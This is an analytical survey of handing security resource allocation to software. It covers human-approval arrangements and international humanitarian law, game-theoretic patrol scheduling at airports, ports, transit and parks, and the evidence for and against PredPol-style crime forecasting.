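# Limits on delegating security resource allocation to machines

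## What is allocated, and what it means to delegate the decision

Security resource allocation means deciding where and when to use scarce means of protection, such as patrols, aircraft, sensors and interceptors. Researchers have written software for parts of this task since the 1970s, because it often reduces to a well-defined mathematical problem of distributing a fixed number of units among a list of places to maximise some quantity. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned Arthur Holland Michel's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a survey of military decision tools. It lists "resource optimization and allocation" among the tools' uses, and includes under it supply schedules, the assignment of weapons to missions and the placing of forces around a defended area.

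International debate about military machines has mostly concerned weapons that select their own targets. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, the debate has widened since 2023 to include targeting, planning and intelligence analysis. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues for judging particular military uses rather than "AI" as a whole. This approach suits allocation well because the same program can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

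A duty officer on a military base might have three patrol teams and five sites to cover overnight: an armoury, a fuel depot, the main gate, a housing area and a clinic. There are ten ways to choose which three sites get a team. The software holds a score for the harm expected at each site if it has no patrol, say 9 for the armoury, 8 for the depot, 6 for the gate, 4 for the housing area and 3 for the clinic. It picks the set with the highest total, which is the armoury, the depot and the gate, with 23 points out of 30. At 2 a.m. a resident reports a break-in, and the score for the housing area rises to 7. The best set now includes the housing area instead of the gate, so the software's output is that the gate team should drive to the housing area.

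People use software for the arithmetic because, although it is trivial with three teams, it is hard with forty teams, two hundred sites, travel times and shift rules. But a person chose the scores, deciding that the armoury is worth three clinics, and no calculation can establish whether that judgement was right.

Real bases often have less freedom than this one. Dinkins (2023), in *Optimizing Security Forces Operations*, describes US Air Force bases where service-wide rules tie teams to posts around priority equipment, which may leave as few as one patrol for everything else. Departing from the rules usually requires a waiver from higher up. Dinkins, who supervises security forces, argues from experience rather than experiment that local commanders should move teams according to current threats. His account shows how much of the allocation can be decided before the duty officer comes on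 shift.

### Four levels of decision

Security decisions fall into four levels. Posture determines which region gets forces, such as whether a second squadron goes to the northern border or stays near the capital. Deployment determines which site the forces occupy. Tasking gives a unit a particular job at a particular time, such as the 2 a.m. move from the gate to the housing area. Engagement is the use of force against a person or an object, such as when a patrol opens fire or a battery launches an interceptor.

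The time available to decide varies widely. Holland Michel's report for the ICRC describes planned targeting operations that last weeks or months and air defence actions that people must take in seconds. An allocation also rarely stays fixed. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Multi-Mission Resource Allocation Tactical Decision Aid*, Ghigliotti, Sprinkle and Tesch (2022) examined convoys, army aviation and a carrier strike group, and found that largely the same events force a new plan in all three: a new mission, changed priorities, resources that run out or that the enemy destroys, or a mission the force can no longer accomplish.

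A choice at one level can narrow the choices below it. Holland Michel describes a planning tool that assigns a high-fragmentation weapon to a target near civilians. The tool has no direct part in the later decision to attack, but the commander who makes that decision has the wrong weapon at hand, and a better one may be hours away.

Levels can also merge. In international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs the conduct of armed conflict, an "attack" is an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, argue that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates it, because from then on it directly endangers anyone in the area who fits its target profile. On a rival reading, the attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. If Boulanin and colleagues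 are right, software that chooses where and when to switch on such a weapon is already launching an attack, while software that sends an unarmed camera drone to the same spot is not.

### Three ways to connect software to patrols

Delegation means letting a machine's output take effect without a person making that particular decision. It includes supervision by veto, in which the order goes out unless a person stops it in time. It also includes action within pre-set limits, in which people restrict the area, the hours, the type of task or the means, and the machine acts inside those limits without further approval. It excludes decision support, in which the software proposes a move and nothing happens until a person approves it.

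The duty officer's program can run under any of these arrangements with the same scores and arithmetic. Only the link between its output and the patrols' radios changes. Suppose the officer spends the first two minutes after the break-in on the phone with the resident.

- With decision support, the proposal waits on the screen, the gate team stays put and the housing area goes without a patrol for two more minutes.
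- With a veto period of thirty seconds, the gate team leaves while the officer is still talking, and the gate stands open although nobody chose to open it.
- With pre-set limits, the base commander wrote weeks ago that the software may move one team at a time between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and never the team at the armoury. The gate team leaves at once and the officer reads about it in a log.

The officer's silence delays the move in the first arrangement and counts as consent in the second. In the third, it has no effect because the commander has already consented to every move of that kind.

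Weapons can be flexible in the same way. In the American Patriot missile system's manual mode, the operator engages the target, while in "auto-fire" mode the system does so by itself. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) use this example in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* and conclude that configuration, rules of engagement and command can determine what kind of system it is, more than its intrinsic features do. A supplier who sells an allocation program as decision support is likewise describing a setting that the customer may be able to change.

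Pre-set limits mostly move people's part in the decision to an earlier point, where they decide about a class of cases without seeing any one of them. The commander approved night moves in general, but whether this one was wise depends on things the rule may not mention, such as a fuel convoy due at the gate at 2:15. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish three ways to control a weapon and recommend combining them. People can limit its task, targets, area and duration, control its surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out, and have someone supervise it who can intervene. A base could likewise combine limits on the software's moves with a button that stops them.

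A weakness specific to decision support is that human approval may mean little. When one tool merges steps that several people used to take separately, the person at the end can do little more than accept or reject the whole plan. Holland Michel cites an experiment, published in 2003, in which a tool for developing courses of action (plan options that state which forces do what, where and in what order) cut planning time from 16 hours to 20 minutes. It is unclear how much of the reasoning a planner can check in the time that remains. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could reduce that checking further. In its observations on the report, the ICRC asks that users be able to understand and challenge the output, and that they keep enough time to deliberate.

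Ghigliotti and colleagues propose decision support in its simplest form. A person activates the tool at a decision point, and the tool runs once on current data and displays the result for the usual chain of command to consider. They analysed the problem but did not build the tool, so their work cannot show whether commanders would question its results under pressure.

Engineers have older terms for these distinctions. People are "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop", which correspond roughly to decision support, supervision by veto and action within pre-set limits. *Beyond Levels of Automation* reserves "in the loop" for people who are actively engaged and directly control the system, a description that hardly fits an officer who approves every proposal unread. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered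 a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They warned that automation changes human work and does not merely replace it. For example, a duty officer who used to choose the moves now watches a screen, which requires a different skill.

### Zones whose boundaries move

Allocation also depends on where security zones begin and end. An adaptive security zone is an area with special rules of access, surveillance or force whose boundary or rules change as conditions change. Suppose that patrols may stop and search any vehicle within 200 metres of the fuel depot, and that software extends the distance to 400 metres whenever a sensor detects an unknown drone. The perimeter doubles, from about 1.3 to 2.5 kilometres, and the area inside it quadruples. The same three teams now have twice the perimeter to watch, so moving the boundary changes the allocation even if no team moves.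 It also makes a driver parked 300 metres from the depot liable to a search, even though the driver has done nothing.

The phrase "adaptive security zone" has no settled legal meaning. It describes how an area works, much as Dinkins writes of an "adaptive security posture" without referring to a legal category. The law behind a zone determines what guards may do inside it. That law may be an airspace rule, a police power, a base commander's authority over military land or the law of armed conflict. Under the law of armed conflict, civilians do not become lawful targets merely by being inside a declared zone.

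### Which law applies

The same patrols may work under different rules on the use of force, depending on whether there is an armed conflict. The ICRC's *How Is the Term “Armed Conflict” Defined in International Humanitarian Law?* (2024) sets out the tests. Between states, any hostile resort to armed force is enough, even a minor skirmish. Where at least one party is a non-state group, that group must be organised and the violence must be sufficiently intense. Signs of organisation include a command structure and the ability to plan operations. For intensity, the ICRC looks at the number and length of clashes, the weapons used and the casualties. The parties' declarations and motives do not determine whether there is an armed conflict.

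Most security work falls below these thresholds. Airport patrols, crime prevention and ordinary border control come under national police law and international human rights law, which allow force only where it is necessary and proportionate to a threat, and potentially lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Some uses of force between states can also fall below the thresholds. The ICRC gives the example of a coast guard crew that meets resistance when it tries to board a foreign vessel over a suspected fishing offence. Once an armed conflict begins, IHL governs the fighting, but human rights law still applies and soldiers may still have policing tasks.

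No central authority announces when policing has become armed conflict. A border force could run an allocation program under police rules on Monday and be in an armed conflict on Tuesday, after an exchange of fire with the neighbouring army. The program would keep applying police rules unless somebody reset it.

Three rules of IHL matter most here. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require people to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it proves unlawful.

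These rules apply only to attacks, and lawyers dispute how far Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty provision on precautions, allows machines to make the decisions. A broader duty to take constant care to spare civilians also covers military operations that are not attacks. Moving a missile battery next to the clinic would trigger that duty even if nobody had fired.

### Questions for comparing cases

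Airport patrols and missile interceptors have little in common as machines. Five questions nevertheless make it possible to compare the decisions behind them.

Allocation decisions differ in how easily people can undo them. The gate team can drive back in ten minutes, a squadron sent to the wrong region may need days to return, and nobody can recall a bullet. Reversing a move does not always reverse its effects, since a thief could walk through the gate before the team gets back.

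In the base example, errors mostly harm the residents, patients and guards, not the people who set the scores. The risk also depends on how the decision is delegated. Blanchard and Bruun call the risk from an autonomous weapon direct, because a false identification can lead straight to lethal force. They call the risk from decision support indirect, because a person must first accept the output and act on it. This extra step protects people only if that person checks the output before acting.

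Some wrong decisions go unnoticed. A team that finds an empty house in the housing area will report it, but nobody reports an intruder who passed the unguarded gate unseen, so the record makes the software look better than it was. Such faults can persist for years because each quiet night seems to confirm the scores.

A short veto period may be a choice rather than a necessity. When a missile is incoming, the decision has to be made before it hits. Other deadlines come from a wish to act faster than the adversary, and in those cases a commander may have room to wait. The ICRC notes that military guidance recognises "tactical patience", a deliberate slowing of the tempo, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

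Allocation decisions differ in whether they change who is exposed to force. Moving a camera from one fence to another mainly changes what the guards can see. Sending an armed team to the housing area at 2 a.m. puts armed people who expect a burglar at the doors of residents who may have come out to check on a noise.

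## Randomised patrols at airports, ports and parks

Given the same scores, the program on the imaginary military base picks the same three sites every night, so a burglar who watches for a week learns that the clinic has no patrol. Police at Los Angeles International Airport had a similar problem before 2007. As Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) report in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, the police ran one vehicle checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and moved it through a fixed sequence of locations that eventually repeated. An attacker who knew the sequence could work out which roads would have no checkpoint on a given date.

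Milind Tambe, then at the University of Southern California, explained in Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport* that the airport has six inbound roads and too few police to staff checkpoints on all of them at all times. He and his colleagues wrote software called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), which schedules patrols at random but makes them more likely at more valuable targets. The police began using it for road checkpoints in August 2007 and for dog patrols in the terminals that November.

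Four related systems followed: IRIS for air marshals, PROTECT for the US Coast Guard, TRUSTS for fare inspectors on the Los Angeles Metro, and PAWS for wildlife rangers. Research programmes rarely get so many projects into the field. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 72 percent of AI projects with social aims never leave research and development. The developers wrote most of the published evaluations of these systems, which is a reason to look closely at how they tested them.

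### How a Stackelberg security game works

The systems grew out of a model called a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker sees it before choosing a response.

1. People list the targets and put values on them: what the attacker gains and the defender loses if an attack succeeds, and what each side gets if a patrol is there.
2. The defender commits to a coverage probability for each target, which is the chance that a patrol is present. There are fewer patrols than targets, so some of these probabilities must be below 1.
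3. The attacker watches for long enough to learn the probabilities, though not where the patrol will be on the day, and picks the target with the highest expected payoff.
4. The software finds the probabilities that leave the defender best off given that response, and then draws an actual schedule from them.

If c(t) is the coverage probability of target t, the attacker's expected payoff there is

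c(t) × covered payoff + (1 − c(t)) × uncovered payoff.

Suppose one patrol has to protect two terminals. An attacker gains 10 at the first terminal or 4 at the second if the patrol is elsewhere, and 0 if it is there. If the patrol always guards the first terminal, the attacker goes to the second and gains 4. Splitting the time evenly is worse, because the attacker can then expect to gain 0.5 × 10 = 5 at the first terminal.

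The best coverage makes the two terminals equally attractive to the attacker. If c is the patrol's share of time at the first terminal, 10(1 − c) must equal 4c, so c = 5/7. The patrol spends the other 2/7 of its time at the second terminal, and the attacker expects 20/7, or about 2.86, at either one. Moving time from one terminal to the other would raise the attacker's expected payoff at the terminal that loses cover.

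This result depends on the attacker knowing the odds but not the day's draw. An attacker who could see the patrol and strike at once would get 4 whenever it was at the first terminal and 10 whenever it was at the second, or about 5.71 on average. Against that attacker, always guarding the first terminal would be better.

Good alarms can also remove the need for random patrols. In *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals*, Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti (2015) studied attackers who can watch the patrol's position and whose attacks take time to complete. If the alarm system detects every attack and raises no false alarms, the best strategy is to stay in one place and wait for a signal, even if the signal gives only a rough location. In a test case based on the Expo 2015 site in Milan, waiting remained the best strategy with false alarm rates of up to 30 percent. Random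 patrols are therefore most useful where guards must already be at the target when an attack begins.

### Checkpoints, air marshals and ferries

The real game at Los Angeles was larger than the two-terminal example. Pita, Jain and colleagues, who described the system in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (2008), modelled several types of attacker because a well-financed group could do more damage than an amateur. In their largest game for the dog patrols, the police had 784 possible assignments, and each attacker could choose one of seven terminals or stay away. The software could solve this game within 80 seconds for the four attacker types the police had asked for.

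The software calculated odds for each possible combination of checkpoints. With three possible checkpoints and two teams, for example, it might give the pair A and B a 70 percent chance and the other two pairs 15 percent each. It then used these odds to draw one combination for each time slot and showed the result to the police in a spreadsheet. An officer could force a checkpoint, forbid one, or require at least one within a set of time slots. If a change went strongly against the calculated odds, the software displayed a warning but left the change in place.

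The developers considered these overrides essential because the police might have intelligence about a particular road. However, Taylor and colleagues report that users did not modify the recommended schedules in practice, and interpret this as a sign of confidence. It could equally mean that few users looked for reasons to object. Either way, ARMOR was designed to support decisions but operated much like delegation. Officers did object to how closely the first dog schedules controlled their patrols, and handlers preferred a looser version that let them respond to events.

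It is hard to say how much safer ARMOR made the airport. In the model, three dogs on its schedule did better than six placed uniformly at random. But that comparison uses the same target values and assumptions about attackers as the schedule, so it cannot be used to check whether they are correct.

Real attacks are so rare that testing the schedule against them is close to impossible. Nobody can count the attacks that ARMOR deterred, and switching it off on alternate days to compare would be impractical and possibly unethical. Much of the relevant data is also sensitive. The available evidence is mostly testimony and arrest records. The airport's police chief, James Butts, called the six-month trial very successful, according to USC's engineering school. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven checkpoint stops, including more than twenty guns in one stop.

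These finds are weak evidence that the schedule worked. A larger security budget had meanwhile allowed the police to run several checkpoints a day instead of one, which would probably have led to more gun finds under any schedule. The police nevertheless kept using ARMOR for ten years, according to *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020), an overview by members of the research group.

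IRIS (Intelligent Randomization in Scheduling) applied the same idea to the Federal Air Marshal Service from 2009. The service has too few armed marshals to cover every flight, and scheduling them is harder than scheduling patrols at an airport because each marshal's flights must form a round trip. The Transportation Security Administration evaluated IRIS independently and found it useful, but Perrault and colleagues give no figures from that evaluation. IRIS was still in use in 2020.

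PROTECT had to account for moving targets, because Coast Guard boats escort passenger ferries in ports such as New York and Boston, and an attacker can strike anywhere along the route. The Coast Guard's data indicated that patrols became less predictable after the system arrived. The Coast Guard also reported more illicit activity in the port, although it had added no boats or crews. This is better evidence than the airport arrests because the amount of patrolling did not grow, but it is still a before-and-after comparison, and smuggling may have changed for other reasons.

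### A controlled trial on the Los Angeles Metro

Fare evasion is far less serious than terrorism, but it happens every day, so it is possible to measure whether a patrol schedule works. The Los Angeles Metro had about 300,000 daily riders and no ticket gates, so sheriff's officers checked tickets on trains and in stations. In *TRUSTS*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2012) simplified the patrols to make them easier to carry out. Interruptions still disrupted four of the first five trial patrols. An officer who stopped to write a citation missed the next train, which made the rest of the schedule useless.

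To handle delays, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, computed a policy instead of a fixed timetable. The policy gives the probability of each next move for every station and time, so an officer who is running late can get a new schedule on a smartphone. In their simulation of one line, riders evaded the fare whenever the expected fine was lower than the $1.50 ticket. A 5 percent chance of delay raised the evasion rate from 11.2 to 74.3 percent if officers abandoned their schedule after a delay, but barely raised it under the new policy.

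The researchers then ran a field experiment on the Blue Line over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Teams of two officers followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days (855 minutes) and schedules with each move drawn uniformly at random on 10 days (765 minutes). The officers did not know which type they had. Both types could adjust to delays, and officers could leave either to go somewhere they thought more promising. The researchers counted "captures", meaning warnings, citations and arrests, in 30-minute segments.

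The game-theoretic schedules led to significantly more captures, although officers could use their own knowledge to improve the random ones. Officers chose to deviate from the random schedules on eight of the ten days and never from the game-theoretic ones. There were 18 delays under the game-theoretic schedules and 16 under the random ones.

This experiment is the strongest evidence for any of the transport systems. It indicates that the schedules sent officers to better places, but it leaves part of the theory untested. Riders had little chance to learn the odds and adapt during 21 days of short patrols, so the results provide little evidence of how the schedules would perform against someone who studies them. The experiment also compared the schedules with uniform randomness, which many agencies use, rather than with schedules planned by experienced officers.

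### Forecasting where poachers set snares

Unlike airport police, rangers have plenty of past offences to learn from, but their records of them are poor. PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) divides a park into one-kilometre squares and learns from patrol records where rangers are likely to find snares. A second component plans routes that start and end at a patrol post. The records are biased because a square without reported snares may be free of poachers or may have had few patrols. Forecasts learned from city crime records have a related weakness.

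Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, tested the forecasts in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose areas that rangers had rarely patrolled, sorted them into high, medium and low predicted risk, and did not tell the rangers the risk levels. The table gives the number of squares in which rangers found signs of poaching, out of those they patrolled.

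| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | none |

The differences are statistically significant in both parks, but the Srepok results are more convincing. At Murchison Falls, rangers walked further in the high-risk areas, so they had more chances to find something. In the first trial there, they had finds in fewer squares per kilometre walked in high-risk areas than in low-risk ones, though the low-risk figure rests on only two squares. At Srepok, effort was similar across the groups and the gap in finds was still large. Xu and colleagues see the rangers' preference for high-risk areas as a sign that the forecasts match expert knowledge.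 It also suggests that the rangers already knew some of what the software predicted.

Two other figures call for more caution. Rangers at Srepok removed over 1,000 snares in the first month of the trial, compared with the 200 or 300 they said they removed in a typical month. But the number of rangers had more than doubled since 2016, and there was no comparison group. The paper also reports that accounting for uncertainty raises the detection of snares by 30 percent on average. This figure comes from scoring the planned routes with the model's own formula, and the field trials did not test the route planner.

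The formula reduces the value of a square if the forecast for it is uncertain. At the most cautious setting, a square with a predicted detection rate of 0.4 and an uncertainty score of 0.5 counts as 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A square with a lower rate of 0.3 but an uncertainty of only 0.1 counts as 0.27, so it ranks higher. Rangers find more snares this way if the model is right, but they also avoid the places they know least about. Xu and colleagues note that a park could instead send patrols to uncertain areas to improve the data.

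### What if the model is wrong?

The target values may be wrong. In the two-terminal example, suppose the second terminal is worth 8 to the attacker, not 4. With coverage of 5/7 and 2/7, the attacker can now expect 5.71 from attacking it. The supposedly optimal schedule therefore does worse than an even split, which would have held the attacker to 5.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that such models can be quite sensitive to errors in the values. When they multiplied all the defender's losses from successful attacks by four, ARMOR's schedules hardly changed. This is a mild test because it leaves the relative importance of the targets unchanged. Multiplying both terminals' values by four would likewise leave the coverage at 5/7 and 2/7. The dangerous mistake is to misjudge one target's value relative to another's. Pita and colleagues found more reassuring results when they tested uncertainty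 about who the attacker is. With two types of attacker, the probability of each checkpoint barely changed as the share of one type rose from 10 to 90 percent.

Real attackers may also fail to pick the best target. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) reviews evidence that people often do not behave as equilibrium theory predicts. This matters little if the game is zero-sum, so that the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains. In the two-terminal example, no attacker can expect more than 2.86, including one who is confused or has never watched the patrols. TRUSTS uses a zero-sum model, so its schedules also guarantee a limit on what any attacker can expect to gain.

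ARMOR's model is not zero-sum, partly because an attacker may gain publicity even from a failed attack, so an attacker's mistake can hurt the defender. To examine this, the developers had volunteers play a computer game in which they tried to steal pirates' treasure, and paid them according to their success. ARMOR's schedules beat uniformly random ones in every condition, whether the players could observe the defence perfectly or not at all. The volunteers were not terrorists, but the result suggests that the schedules can work even when opponents are not perfectly rational.

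Researchers have also modelled irrational attackers. In a "quantal response" model, attackers choose better targets more often but sometimes choose worse ones. PAWS uses past records to model how poachers respond to patrols, which works because there are thousands of them. There are almost no records of airport attacks, so any model of the attacker's mistakes has to come from experts or volunteers.

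The standard solution assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between targets will pick the one that is better for the defender. In *Pure or Unstable* (June 2026), Bulinski, White and Nguyen prove that, for almost all possible payoffs, the defender's best commitment either involves no randomness or is unstable. In the unstable case, the attacker has another equally good response that leaves the defender worse off.

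If the two sides value the terminals differently in the two-terminal example, the defender's expected loss can depend heavily on which one the attacker chooses. Suppose that the attacker's values are still 10 and 4, but a successful attack costs the defender 6 at the first terminal and 12 at the second. The standard solution again covers the terminals with probabilities 5/7 and 2/7. Both are then equally attractive to the attacker, but the defender's expected loss is 1.71 if the attacker chooses the first and 8.57 if the attacker chooses the second.

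The defender can break the tie by guarding the first terminal slightly less. With 70 percent coverage there, the attacker strictly prefers the first terminal, and the expected loss rises only to 1.80. But an attacker who misjudges the odds a little could still choose the second terminal and cause a loss of 8.40. With 50 percent coverage, the attacker would have to make a much larger mistake to choose the second terminal, but the expected loss at the first rises to 3. Methods exist for choosing such a margin, although Bulinski and colleagues say these methods do not scale.

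How much this matters depends on the game. Zero-sum games, such as TRUSTS and the original version of the two-terminal example, are always stable. For ARMOR's dog patrols, Taylor and colleagues compared attackers who break ties in the defender's favour, at random, and against the defender, and found that the defender's payoff was similar in all three cases. The theorem is a good reason to run this check before adopting a schedule, but it does not mean the deployed schedules were bad.

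### What to leave to the software

Randomly choosing a patrol schedule is among the easiest security decisions to delegate to a machine. The police can move a checkpoint within hours, and nobody has to decide in seconds. Every schedule deliberately leaves some places unguarded, so a single unlucky draw does not mean the system has malfunctioned. The schedule affects which drivers pass a checkpoint, but officers still decide whom to search and whether to use force.

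Requiring a person to approve each draw could even make the schedule worse, because people are bad at being random. A commander following the 5/7 and 2/7 schedule might refuse to send the patrol to the second terminal two days in a row because it seems wasteful. After each day there, an observant attacker would know that the second terminal will be unguarded the next day and could get 4 instead of 2.86. It makes more sense for people to set the limits beforehand and step in only when they have information that the software lacks, such as a tip about a particular road.

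At Los Angeles, airport safety experts assigned values to the targets, ultimately basing them on the number of lives at risk, using data on passenger numbers by time and place. Someone had to decide that lives were the right measure and how to weigh them against other kinds of harm. Attacks are too rare to reveal a bad choice, so experience is unlikely to correct it.

More data would not settle these questions either. PAWS gives rangers one point for every poaching attack they detect, so a snare that threatens a wild pig counts as much as one that threatens a leopard. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues) describes a system that plans transit patrols against fare evasion, terrorism and crime together. Its users have to decide how many fare evaders they are willing to miss to add one counter-terrorism patrol. In the two-terminal example, the second terminal gets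 a patrol two days out of seven because somebody rated it at 4.

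## Police patrols sent by crime forecasts

Burglaries and car thefts are common enough that police can estimate the risk at each place from their own records, whereas attacks on airports are so rare that experts have to supply the scores for each target. In place-based crime forecasting, a program divides the map into small boxes, uses past crime reports to give each box a risk score, and lists the highest-scoring boxes for patrols to visit on the next shift. Unlike the security games used at airports, these forecasts do not model an opponent who watches the patrols and adapts.

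The main example is PredPol, an American product that its owners renamed Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. Researchers and journalists produced detailed evidence for and against it.

### From crime reports to map boxes

PredPol's founders borrowed their model from seismology, where an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the expected rate of crime in box n at time t as

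λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

The background rate μₙ comes from the crimes in that box over the past 365 days. The sum runs over earlier crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. θ is the average number of further crimes each crime triggers, and ω determines how quickly this effect fades.

Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary yesterday adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.018, which nearly doubles the rate to 0.038. A box with a background rate of 0.05 and no recent crime would still rank higher. After 30 days, the burglary adds only about 0.001.

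In Los Angeles, the program recalculated the scores every morning and mapped the 20 highest-scoring boxes for each shift. Each box was 150 metres square, about the size of a city block. Officers received the map at roll call and went to the boxes when they had time. Nobody had to approve each box, but officers decided whether to go and what to do there.

On average, 97 percent of the program's boxes were in the same place the next day, and 62 percent were still there 30 days later. For boxes that human analysts chose, the figures were 27 and 3 percent. Much of the program's work was therefore finding places with persistent crime.

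### The Los Angeles trial

Mohler and colleagues tested accuracy in two districts of Kent, England, and in the Southwest division of the Los Angeles police. An analyst and the program each picked 20 boxes per shift. The researchers counted the crimes inside the boxes when officers were not using the boxes to direct patrols. The table gives the share of all target crimes that each method captured.

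| Area | Program | Analyst | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The program outperformed the analysts in all three places and saved labour. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day on the task, and the Los Angeles analysts spent one and a half to two. The program also outperformed simple maps of the past three or seven days' crimes. Mohler and colleagues did not report a comparison with a plain count of crimes over the past year, which might have found many of the same boxes without an aftershock model.

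The field trial ran in three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, covering 510 days across them. The analyst and the program each made a map every day, and a random draw decided which one officers got. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds.

Its best-known result is a 7.4 percent reduction in burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Mohler and colleagues estimated this by relating each day's crimes to the minutes officers spent in the boxes. With the program's maps, every 1,000 minutes was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have about 58. With the analysts' maps, every 1,000 minutes was associated with 0.47 fewer crimes, which was not statistically significant.

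The 7.4 percent therefore compares patrols in the program's boxes with no directed patrols, and does not measure the program's advantage over analysts. That advantage is 0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes, but the published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.67 either way, so it could easily be due to chance.

Using patrol time is also a problem because the random draw determined which map officers had, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went when they were free, so a day with many burglaries may have left them less time for the boxes. This could make patrols look effective even if they deterred nobody.

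Comparing whole days avoids this problem. In the Foothill division, the published counts are 346 crimes over 62 days with the program's maps and 347 over 62 days with the analyst's. The program could still have helped, because the trial was too small to detect its estimated advantage of about 0.3 crimes a day. There is good evidence that the program predicted crime better than analysts, but only weak evidence that it prevented more crime. Two of the authors co-founded PredPol and three others sat on its advisory board, as the paper discloses.

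### The check in Plainfield

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined forecasts the product made in ordinary use in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, from February to December 2018. The journalists excluded 129 boxes that officers had visited, because a patrol might have deterred a crime there, which left 23,631 forecasts. They counted a forecast as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in that box during the shift, which lasted 11 hours and 15 minutes.

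Fewer than 100 forecasts were correct, a success rate below half a percent. The rate was 0.6 percent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 percent for burglaries.

The Los Angeles results and The Markup's findings can both be correct because the two studies measured different things. Mohler and colleagues calculated the share of crimes that fell inside boxes, whereas The Markup calculated the share of boxes that had a crime. In the developers' own accuracy test in Southwest, 46 reported target crimes fell inside the program's boxes over 117 days. With 20 boxes in each of two shifts a day, that is 46 crimes for 4,680 boxes, so about 99 percent of the boxes had no reported target crime during the shift.

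Most of the Plainfield forecasts were bound to be wrong, because the software produced about 80 a day and the city never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day. The Markup's analysis shows that an officer sent to a box would almost never have encountered the predicted crime. It does not show whether another method would have done better, because The Markup gives no figure for boxes chosen by an analyst or at random.

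Plainfield officials said that they never used the software to direct patrols and that the 129 visits were coincidences. But a former sergeant quoted on the company's website claimed to have trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. If the officials are right, the department paid $20,500 for the first year of a tool that its officers ignored. In that case, the data can be used to judge how accurate the forecasts were, but not whether patrols based on them reduced crime.

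Officers may also have had little to learn from the forecasts. In Elgin, Illinois, many thought they could make similar predictions from experience, according to a 2019 thesis by the city's police chief, Ana Lalley. The company told her department that the software might not be very effective in places with little crime.

A wrong forecast can waste an officer's time, and it may also lead to stops of residents that would not otherwise have happened. The criminologist David Weisburd, who had reviewed an early paper by two of the founders, told The Markup that sending police somewhere can itself lead to harm.

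### What replaced PredPol

When Geolitica closed, the American company SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and began moving its customers to a patrol-management platform called ResourceRouter. SoundThinking said it had not bought any of Geolitica's crime prediction code. But it had bought HunchLab, another company's forecasting product, in 2018, so place-based forecasting continued after PredPol ended.

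Geolitica had begun to make forecasting optional before it closed. In 2022, it offered the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and only the most expensive included automated daily patrol guidance. The lower levels offered maps of where officers had been and let the department set its own patrol locations. The department chose the cheapest. American forces in 2025 and 2026 are therefore more likely to encounter forecasting as an optional part of a larger platform than as a separate product. European Commission guidance from both years still uses place-based forecasts as an example, although this does not show how many forces use them.

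Police can also use a risk map without sending patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, an analysis of crime data and land use, using a method called risk terrain modelling, showed that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to develop first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces.

### When patrols create the data

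Patrols can also distort the forecasts used to direct them. Suppose two districts each have 10 crimes per period, but police records start at 6 crimes for the first and 4 for the second. Every patrol goes to the district with more recorded crime, and police record only the crimes that patrols find. The records are 16 and 4 after one period, then 26 and 4 after two. The first district's share of recorded crime has risen from 60 to 87 percent, although both districts have the same amount of crime.

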